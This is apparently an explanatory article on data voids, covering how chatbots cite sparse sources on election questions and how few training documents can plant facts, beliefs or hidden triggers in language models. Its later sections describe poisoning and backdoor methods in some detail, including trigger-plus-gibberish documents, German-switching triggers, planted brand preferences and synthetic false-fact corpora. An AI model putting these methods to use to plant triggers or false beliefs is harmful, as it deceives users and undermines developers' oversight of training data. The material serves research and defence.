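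The Post found many mistakes on the site. It credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated this error in an answer to the Post. The site also combined two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and listed the wrong committee jobs for several members of the House of Representatives.

The Husted answer shows that a mistake by one small publisher could reach voters through a chatbot made by one of the world's largest companies. But the 75% citation rate doesn't show how many of Copilot's answers were wrong, or whether the site determined their content. Copilot may have cited other pages in the same answers, and much of the information on the Ballot Brief may be accurate.

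Even a heavily covered election raises thousands of questions that few people have written about. In the US midterms, voters elect all 435 members of the House and thousands of state and local officials. National newspapers cover the closest races in detail, but a voter may want to know which committees a safe incumbent sits on, how two candidates for a county office differ, or whether a senator supported a bill. For such questions, the relevant topic share is each source's share of the pages that answer the question, however many articles cover the midterms as a whole.

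Many of the facts exist elsewhere. Congress publishes its votes and committee members, but a voter may have to combine several official pages to get an answer. A site with a plainly written page for each candidate can match the question better. Chatbots may favour such a page for that reason, as the older models did in Wan and colleagues' experiments, even when official records are more reliable. This is only a possible explanation because the Post measured citations, not the reasons for them.

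Torres Ezrick was previously chief marketing officer at Rumble, a video service that Werdmuller calls far-right, and Werdmuller worries that Torres Ezrick's politics could affect what voters read. But the errors Werdmuller quotes don't show a consistent bias. Merging two people with the same name looks like a failure to check automated work. The site could dominate these answers without containing any deliberate falsehoods.

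### How well do chatbots answer other election questions?

Chatbots seem to do better when a public authority has published a direct answer. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 responses about voting in ten states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study by ISD's American branch. They asked six models, in English and Spanish, both ordinary questions about matters such as registration and postal voting and leading questions about disputed claims. The ordinary questions mostly led to government sources.

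In English, 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter needed, about 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 89%, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so these figures probably understate how well chatbots do across the country.

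The outdated answers point to another kind of gap, which can form without anyone planting false information. When a state changes its voting rules, years of accurate pages become wrong at once, and the new rules may appear on only a few official pages. DeepSeek gave outdated information most often, in 20% of its English answers.

Spanish answers were worse, with only 55% accurate and complete. A lack of Spanish-language election information could be part of the reason, but the models may also handle Spanish less well, and the audit didn't separate these explanations.

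De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models on false claims about elections. All six usually rejected the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time in English, which resembles the result for broad questions in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. But the study used recurring claims, such as those about noncitizen voting and insecure drop boxes, which journalists and officials have debunked many times, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new rumour in one county.

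States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in six swing states. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors in 2025. Accuracy improved in 2026, but States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its responses and Google's AI in 55.6%. A voter who gets an incomplete answer may therefore not learn where to find the rest.

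Chatbots did much worse in the Post's tests of personalised voter guides. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, summarises the Post's review of 3,000 guides written by chatbots. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to identify the congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they named the correct district only about 41% of the time overall. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate seat that wasn't up for election, and a guide for Wyoming listed municipal candidates as running for federal seats.

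Wilkins reports that the false information in these guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. Some errors may not have been caused by missing sources, since official tools can match an address to a district and a chatbot may fail to use them. But a site that publishes automatically generated pages about every race can supply an answer even when its information is wrong.

Relatively few Americans ask chatbots about elections. In a Pew survey from late October 2026, 8% of voters said they had used one to look up election information. Many more may see AI answers without seeking them out. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, about 60% of Americans say they read the AI summaries in search results.

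## What does a model learn about a subject that few sources describe?

Copilot and ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief because their web searches found it, and one retrieved page can be enough to change an answer. A model that answers without searching has only what it learned in training, and a single document in the training set may have no effect on its answers, even if nobody else has written about the subject.

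### How a fact enters the weights

Suppose a training set contains the seller's sentence "Ulvexa is safe for children". Training on this sentence adjusts the model's weights so that "safe" becomes slightly more likely after "Ulvexa is". Training then continues on billions of other sentences, which adjust the same weights. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each exposure to a fact raises the probability the model assigns to it, and that later training gradually reduces this gain.

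Forgetting follows a power law, fast at first and then slower. Suppose, hypothetically, that the gain from a document halves whenever the number of training steps since the exposure grows tenfold. One document read at the start of a million-step run would leave 1/64 of its initial gain by the end. A hundred documents read at equal intervals, each adding the same initial gain, would together leave about 2.2 times one document's initial gain, or roughly 140 times what the single early document leaves.

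Chang and colleagues found that models forgot faster when their training data contained duplicates, so posting the same page a hundred times may have less than a hundred times the effect of posting it once. Models forgot less when they trained in larger batches, where each adjustment of the weights drew on more text. Longer pretraining did not make models noticeably better at learning and retaining facts.

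In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from quizzes such as TriviaQA and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more documents mentioned both, and the researchers report evidence that the documents caused the improvement. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions that few training documents support. Letting a model retrieve documents reduced the problem.

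*LMEnt* (2025) followed models through pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps and found that how often a fact appeared did not alone determine whether the model learned or forgot it. The outcome may also depend on when in training the fact appears, and on whether documents call the subject by its full name or by something vaguer.

### When a rare fact does not stick

Researchers call the enormous number of facts that each appear only a few times in the training data the "long tail". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews why models lose these facts. On average, a fact influences the weights in proportion to how often it appears, so training reinforces common facts steadily but reinforces rare ones only a few times and then overwrites them. A model can also reduce its errors by learning what is usual. If a text introduces somebody from 18th-century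 France, "peasant" is a safer guess than the name of any particular person.

A rare name usually breaks into several tokens, which makes it harder to learn as a unit. Even if the model retains a fact, the user may never see it, because many systems discard the least likely words when they write an answer.

After training on the seller's few pages, a model might repeat them, answer that it has no information about Ulvexa, or make something up. Badhe and colleagues report that models often write fluent falsehoods about rare subjects instead of expressing doubt. Post-training can teach a model to hedge or decline instead. The same chatbot can respond in both ways. Before Guerra and colleagues published their planted pages, ChatGPT denied that most of the invented topics existed but linked a few to something real.

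An invented answer about Ulvexa would probably describe a typical herbal supplement, with typical ingredients and warnings. The parent would be misinformed, but the seller would not have influenced the answer. A search engine that finds one page on a subject returns that page, whereas a model that has learned little about the subject can fall back on patterns from thousands of others.

Models differ greatly in how much they learn about a subject that few sources describe. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models without web access on 1,094 questions written from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. A response failed if it contained no correct answer or included a wrong one. The smallest version of Qwen3.5, with 2 billion weights, failed on 81% of the questions, and the largest, with 397 billion, failed on 8.5%. Kimi-K3,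 which has more than a trillion weights, failed on 2.4%.

These results are much better than the 2022 estimate would suggest, but the questions weren't about data voids. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia also supported its answers, so they would have excluded a claim that appeared only on a seller's blog. Models also do worse on some specialised subjects. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

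### How many documents does it take to plant a false fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to answer and act as if false facts were true. Safety researchers use this technique to test how models behave under such a false belief. For each fact, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it holds. A language model then turned this description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents. The team further trained a finished chatbot, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents.

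Researchers tested sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to believe the facts at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they mostly accepted the more plausible facts when asked about them directly. Additional documents made them more likely to accept absurd facts. Writing 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, so the expense would not stop many people.

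Most people who write about obscure subjects write far less than these amounts. The botanist's 30 documents make up 43% of the material on her topic, but they are less than a sixtieth of the smallest amount in that range. The Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year and could easily supply enough text if developers left it in their training data.

But the experiment's numbers are hard to apply to pretraining. In the main runs, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents about one false fact with 40,000 ordinary web pages, so the planted text made up 50% of the corpus. In a real collection, it would make up a few millionths or less. The false documents also came at the very end of training, so no later text could weaken their effect. On the other hand, most of the planted facts had to override something the model already knew. A fact about an unknown supplement would have nothing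 to override, so it might need fewer documents. Nobody has yet measured that in a full-sized pretraining run.

When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but repeated a much smaller set of documents, models accepted the plausible facts about as readily. But with one absurd fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%. The researchers tested their models straight after training, so these results don't contradict Chang and colleagues' finding that duplicates speed up forgetting.

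The variety of documents a model had read affected how widely it applied a false fact. Models that had read paraphrases of one description could state the fact when asked. Models that had read many kinds of document could do this too, and were much better at applying the fact to questions that did not mention it.

A newer experiment produced much smaller numbers, but it tested something different. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any fact stated in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on 80 facts it had never seen. The table shows how often the model acted on a new fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt.

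| Training documents for each of the 40 facts | Rate of belief in new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

These rates measure a general habit of accepting stated facts, so they don't show that one document is enough to plant a fact. The number of different facts had a much larger effect on this habit. In a separate test with simpler questions and 100 documents per fact, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents when they wanted to plant a single fact for comparison.

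As a side effect, the models with a single planted fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. It is unclear whether a small amount of false text among billions of ordinary documents would do similar damage, since these models had seen little except such text at the end of their training.

### Which planted facts last?

A model might repeat a false fact but abandon it as soon as someone objects, so Slocum and colleagues tested 24 planted facts in several ways. They gave the models practical tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

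Planted facts usually survived all of this, except for the most absurd ones. Some models tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented documents. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. One model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

In the strictest test, the researchers looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that would separate planted falsehoods from true statements.

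| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
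| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The first kind is most like a data void, since the original training data contained nothing to contradict these claims. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because the researchers chose surprising real events and planted the claim that they had not happened. The original model therefore often assigned a higher probability to the false version, an advantage that a false claim about an invented supplement doesn't have. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training predicted fairly well whether it would treat the claim as true afterward.

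The gravity example shows that a model can rely on a false claim in one task and reject it in another. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked it to find mistakes.

The apparent authority of the documents hardly mattered. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing every name and institution, did not change how strongly models believed the facts. Using plain instead of technical language weakened belief slightly on some tests. In Schuster's experiment, by contrast, models given conflicting statements in a prompt favored those from governments and newspapers. A contributor who writes for training data may therefore gain little from posing as an expert.

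Slocum and colleagues also put the false facts into prompts instead of training data. The models used them in their answers but often abandoned them when challenged. Retrieved pages also reach a model as text in its prompt, so a user may be able to talk a chatbot out of a claim from a retrieved page more easily than one it learned in training. The experiment did not test this directly, since it used specially written instructions rather than search results.

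### What happens when documents disagree?

Most subjects have more than one source, and the sources may contradict each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in some training sets, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

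He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones that the procedure could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + the sum of *P*(wrong) over all wrong solutions)

Correct and wrong solutions were equally common, so a model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%. The largest model in the first set of experiments, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one false rule. The 1.2-point shortfall from 50% almost disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights scored 54.5% to 57% with random errors and about 50% with a consistent rule.

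The first version of the paper made the preference look much stronger because it compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong ones. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as each wrong one, although the model has no preference for the truth. By that older measure, the 86-million-weight model picked the correct solution 87% of the time. Krestnikov has since withdrawn three of the original claims, including the claim that the preference appears in models of every size. He also no longer presents it as a measured result that truth wins because it is easier to compress.

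When a consistent false rule was more common in the examples than the truth, the models usually preferred it. They did so in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the examples, and in 90% when it made up 80%. A source that supplies 60% of the text on a topic can therefore have more than 60% of the influence. Random errors had much less effect. Even with four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution kept 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the examples.

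This would help a coordinated group on an obscure subject. Ten amateurs who misremember a plant's properties will probably make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a seller who publishes the same false dosage on ten websites repeats one mistake ten times. Krestnikov's experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial chatbots, but a test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. When he consistently replaced names, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The truth did beat one consistent rule of a different design, by about 56% to 44%, and he has no explanation for that.

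A model may still pick up clues from the surrounding text about whether a claim is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained very small models on invented facts and found that they memorised individual facts first and only later began to represent true and false statements differently. In the training data, false statements appeared next to other false statements, so recognising one helped the model predict the next. This suggests that a page full of familiar conspiracy theories could make a model less confident in a new claim on the same page, but that the model would have no such clue if the claim appeared among accurate statements.

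In that experiment, "true" means the version that appears most often in the training data. If a subject has only one source, that source's version is the most common one.

### One answer out of two

Pan and colleagues tested how models handle real disagreements by asking questions that each had two reported answers. For example, one web page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave both about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 44% of the time.

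A reader who sees only one date of birth for a person has no reason to suspect that another exists. Giving both isn't always more accurate, because a person has only one, but it lets the reader know that there is something to check.

The number of documents for each answer helps explain which answers the models left out. Pan and colleagues counted these documents in a public collection because most developers don't disclose their training data. Models were more likely to know something about the subject when the more common answer had more documents, and more likely to give both answers when the less common one did. An increase of one standard deviation in documents for the less common answer was associated with a 15-percentage-point rise in complete answers. These are correlations, and the collection may differ from the data any of the models trained on.

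This is mildly encouraging for a botanist who disagrees with a popular mistake. Her view can appear in a model's answer even if more people repeat the mistake, although she probably has to publish more than a page or two.

Some of the answers that models left out were stored in their weights. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both answers 14 percentage points more often with reasoning on than with it off or at a low setting. Smaller models gained little from reasoning, and the smallest did slightly worse, in some cases because their reasoning led them to treat one answer as the consensus. On 206 of the 1,094 questions, none of the 32 models gave both answers.

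Completeness also varied by subject. Across all the models, 39% of responses about people, organisations and events were complete, but only 6% of those about consumer products and services were. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data, and Wikipedia has much more about prominent people than about product prices.

### A phrase that nobody meant to write

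In all the experiments, someone chose what to plant, but the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got into language models by accident. The phrase is nonsense, though it resembles scanning electron microscopy, a common laboratory technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal Bacteriological Reviews. Each page had two columns, and the digitising software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

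The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a separate mistake. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

In November 2022, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper and commented on it on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, then searched for the phrase and found it in several more papers. He suspected that a language model had picked it up from a scan of an old paper and that people had copied the model's text into other papers. Elsevier, which had published one of them, first defended the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

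Snoswell and colleagues tested the idea by having language models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it. In a version of GPT-3.5, continuations with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, the archive that Osmanovic Thunström also had in mind when she invented her eye disease.

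GPT-3 appeared in 2020, before most of the papers with the phrase, so it may have learned the phrase from a handful of sources. Completing a familiar passage is much easier than applying a fact, which may explain why so few sources could be enough when Slocum and colleagues' experiments used thousands of documents. The researchers who tested models for the phrase took their prompts from the papers that contained the error. The models' completions therefore show that they had memorised some of the text, but not that they would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a student who asked how to photograph a cell. The scans may also exist in many copies online, so the true number of exposures is unknown.

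By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, according to Google Scholar, and each could become training data for a later model. A developer could remove every document containing the phrase, but that would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. Those articles may eventually do more good than a filter, because when a subject has so few sources, a few widely copied corrections can outnumber the original errors.

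### State media in training data

Governments can produce far more text than a careless scanner or a lone supplement seller. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied how much of this text reaches language models. They began with two collections of Chinese articles: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

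In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl, about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. The highest figure is almost 15 times the overall rate, so the share of the whole corpus again understates the share on particular topics. Some matching pages may have quoted the state's words to criticise them.

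Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked government and news sites would fail to exclude most of this text. The state-coordinated material supplied about 40 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia did.

To check whether commercial models had trained on similar text, the researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave the first ten words of each to several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and asked them to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for typical phrases from the Chinese web.

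The pretraining experiment used Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on relatively little Chinese text. Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of it, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard post-training in English. After pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two sets had the same effect, but it was weaker.

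When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, as did the model trained on 64,000 random web pages. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country. The model trained on the other state-controlled news answered that China was not an autocracy but had a hybrid system.

The 6,400 articles fall within the range of document counts at which models learned the facts that Slocum and colleagues planted. Both studies added the documents after the original pretraining, so neither shows what effect the same number would have if a developer mixed them into a full pretraining run. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese text, so the new articles had less to outweigh. But Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1.

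The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and also to English. If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers, and asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

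Larger models showed a bigger gap. A language model judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 73% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and 84% of pairs from GPT-4o. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Waight and colleagues report the same pattern in the newest models available when they published in May 2026.

A difference between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of the government whether or not it controls the press, and some may leave out criticism because they fear punishment. The pretraining experiment addresses part of this objection, since scripted articles had more effect than other articles on the same events, but it can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from scripted news.

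Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 other countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a language. They asked about each country's government and institutions in English and in the local language. The answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than those in English where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or were slightly more critical in the local one. This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, and the researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive on its own.

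A state can create some of the conditions of a data void within one language, even on a subject that millions of documents discuss, such as Chinese politics. Scripted news adds to the government's documents on a subject and censorship reduces everyone else's, so both raise the government's share of the total. State media are also easier for crawlers to collect because they are usually free, while many independent newspapers charge readers.

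Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. An institution can meet these conditions whether its intentions are good or bad. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way. The dominant source on vaccination schedules is usually the one parents should hear from.

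## Can a few documents outweigh a vast training corpus?

A small contributor, such as the seller of Ulvexa, would seem likely to lose influence as the corpus grows. If a developer collects ten times as much ordinary text and the seller writes nothing new, the seller's share of the corpus falls to about a tenth of what it was.

Researchers who study data poisoning (placing material in training data to change what the model does) used to make a similar assumption. They usually measured an attacker's effort as a percentage of the corpus. This makes large models look safer, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, far more than most people could write or place.

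### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models were trained on more text, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. In total they trained 72 models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random through the text.

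The planted documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a rare string, called a trigger. Each document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the replies, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger.

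An attack using 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but one using 100 documents failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest read over 20 times as much clean text. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of the same size made little difference either.

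Souly and colleagues got similar results with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. When they continued pretraining a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, success depended on the number of planted samples it had been trained on, not their share of the text. The same was true in post-training, where GPT-3.5 needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

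The figure of 250 documents is not an established threshold for today's leading models, whose developers train them on trillions of tokens. A model also learns to write gibberish after a strange string much more easily than it learns a fact. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to get models to act on a false claim.

### Is a trigger a data void?

One way to understand the result is to see the trigger as a kind of data void. Clean text hardly ever contains the string, so the attacker writes nearly all the documents that do. This is an interpretation, since Souly and colleagues don't describe it this way.

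Suppose that one in every million clean documents mentions an ordinary subject and none contains the trigger. A contributor then writes 250 documents about the subject and 250 with the trigger.

| Clean documents in the corpus | Corpus share of each set of 250 | Topic share, ordinary subject | Topic share, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 20% | 100% |
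| 10 billion | 0.0000025% | 2.4% | 100% |

More clean text lowers the corpus share in both cases, but lowers the topic share only for the ordinary subject. On this reading, a fixed number of documents should keep working for a trigger, and perhaps for an invented name such as Ulvexa. Changing what models say about a subject that others also write about should take more documents as the corpus grows.

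A short proof in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) helps explain why clean data may not remove a planted rule. It concerns programs that sort molecules into classes. Take an ordinary classifier and alter it so that it always gives one fixed answer when a molecule contains the trigger, in this case a rare chemical structure. Then, on clean data,

error rate of altered classifier ≤ error rate of original + *P*(trigger present and fixed answer wrong)

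If the trigger never appears in clean data, the last term is zero and the altered classifier is at least as accurate as the original. The rule then causes no mistakes on clean examples for training to correct. But the proof is about accuracy, so it doesn't show how many documents it takes to plant the rule.

Clean text can still weaken a planted behavior. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding planted samples and continued training on clean text, the model switched to German less and less often, even though the clean text did not contain the trigger. This may be the same kind of forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured for facts.

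Adding clean data can also strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

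Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model work out what the German goes with. In the first 5,000 examples, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so either could be responsible. The clean lists have the same task without the name, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple statistical model:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

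*L* is how strongly the trigger brings out the behaviour, from 0 to 1. There are *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and *a* and *c* are constants. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (*q* = 1) raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. Similarly, in the experiment the model never answered in German when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

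The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names, so it depends on having a trigger. They tested it mainly by further training small, finished models, and nobody knows whether it occurs in pretraining. They also cite an earlier study of a planted preference in which clean data did dilute the effect, almost eliminating it when a quarter of the examples came from an unaffected model.

### Claims that meet competition

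Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, came close to varying topic share directly. They chose 52 facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, and paired each with a plausible falsehood, such as that they hit a ball. They wrote both versions in several styles, from forum posts to academic prose, and continued pretraining models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on different mixtures of the true and false texts.

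| False share of the text | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The models gave more false answers as the false share rose, but the percentage of false answers was always lower than the false share. The models had presumably learned the true versions in their original pretraining, so even in the 100% mixture the false versions competed with the true ones. For most mixtures, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version.

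Common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which goes against the data-void reading because specialised facts probably had less support in the original training data. The reason is unclear, and 52 facts are too few for a firm comparison. The extra training text also covered only these facts, so the experiment can't show how many documents would have the same effect in an ordinary corpus.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic mixture of training data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on ordinary web pages and a small amount of text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model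 with no preference would do so about half the time.

When the planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size, a difference of 19.0 points. Even at 0.001%, the difference was 11.2 points.

People have written a great deal about all six companies, so under the data-void reading, more clean text should weaken the effect. The results don't clearly show this. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to estimate the amount of planted text and compare models trained on similar amounts.

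| Model | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (estimate) | Shift before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model was trained on 11 times as much text as the smaller one, but about the same amount of planted text had about the same effect on both. Perhaps the larger model learned more from each example. Souly and colleagues could check this because they trained models of the same size on different amounts of text, which Graf and colleagues did not do.

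The planted text may also have had less competition than the companies' fame suggests. Millions of pages mention Boeing, but not many discuss whether pilots prefer its planes to Airbus's, which is one of the questions in the planted text. As with the chatbots' answers about the midterms, the text's influence may depend on its share of the pages on that narrow question.

Medicine is another subject with plenty of accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training set. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. A small amount of misinformation can therefore have an effect even when accurate text is plentiful, but measuring how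 much the accurate text reduces that effect would require a comparison with an obscure disease or drug.

These experiments don't settle the prediction about competition. A direct test would plant equal numbers of documents about an invented drug and a famous one in corpora of several sizes, then check whether only the famous drug requires more planted documents as the corpus grows.

### What is left after post-training?

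Most people use post-trained models, and post-training greatly weakened the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the shifts when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Model | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million weights | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million weights | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
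| 709 million weights | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

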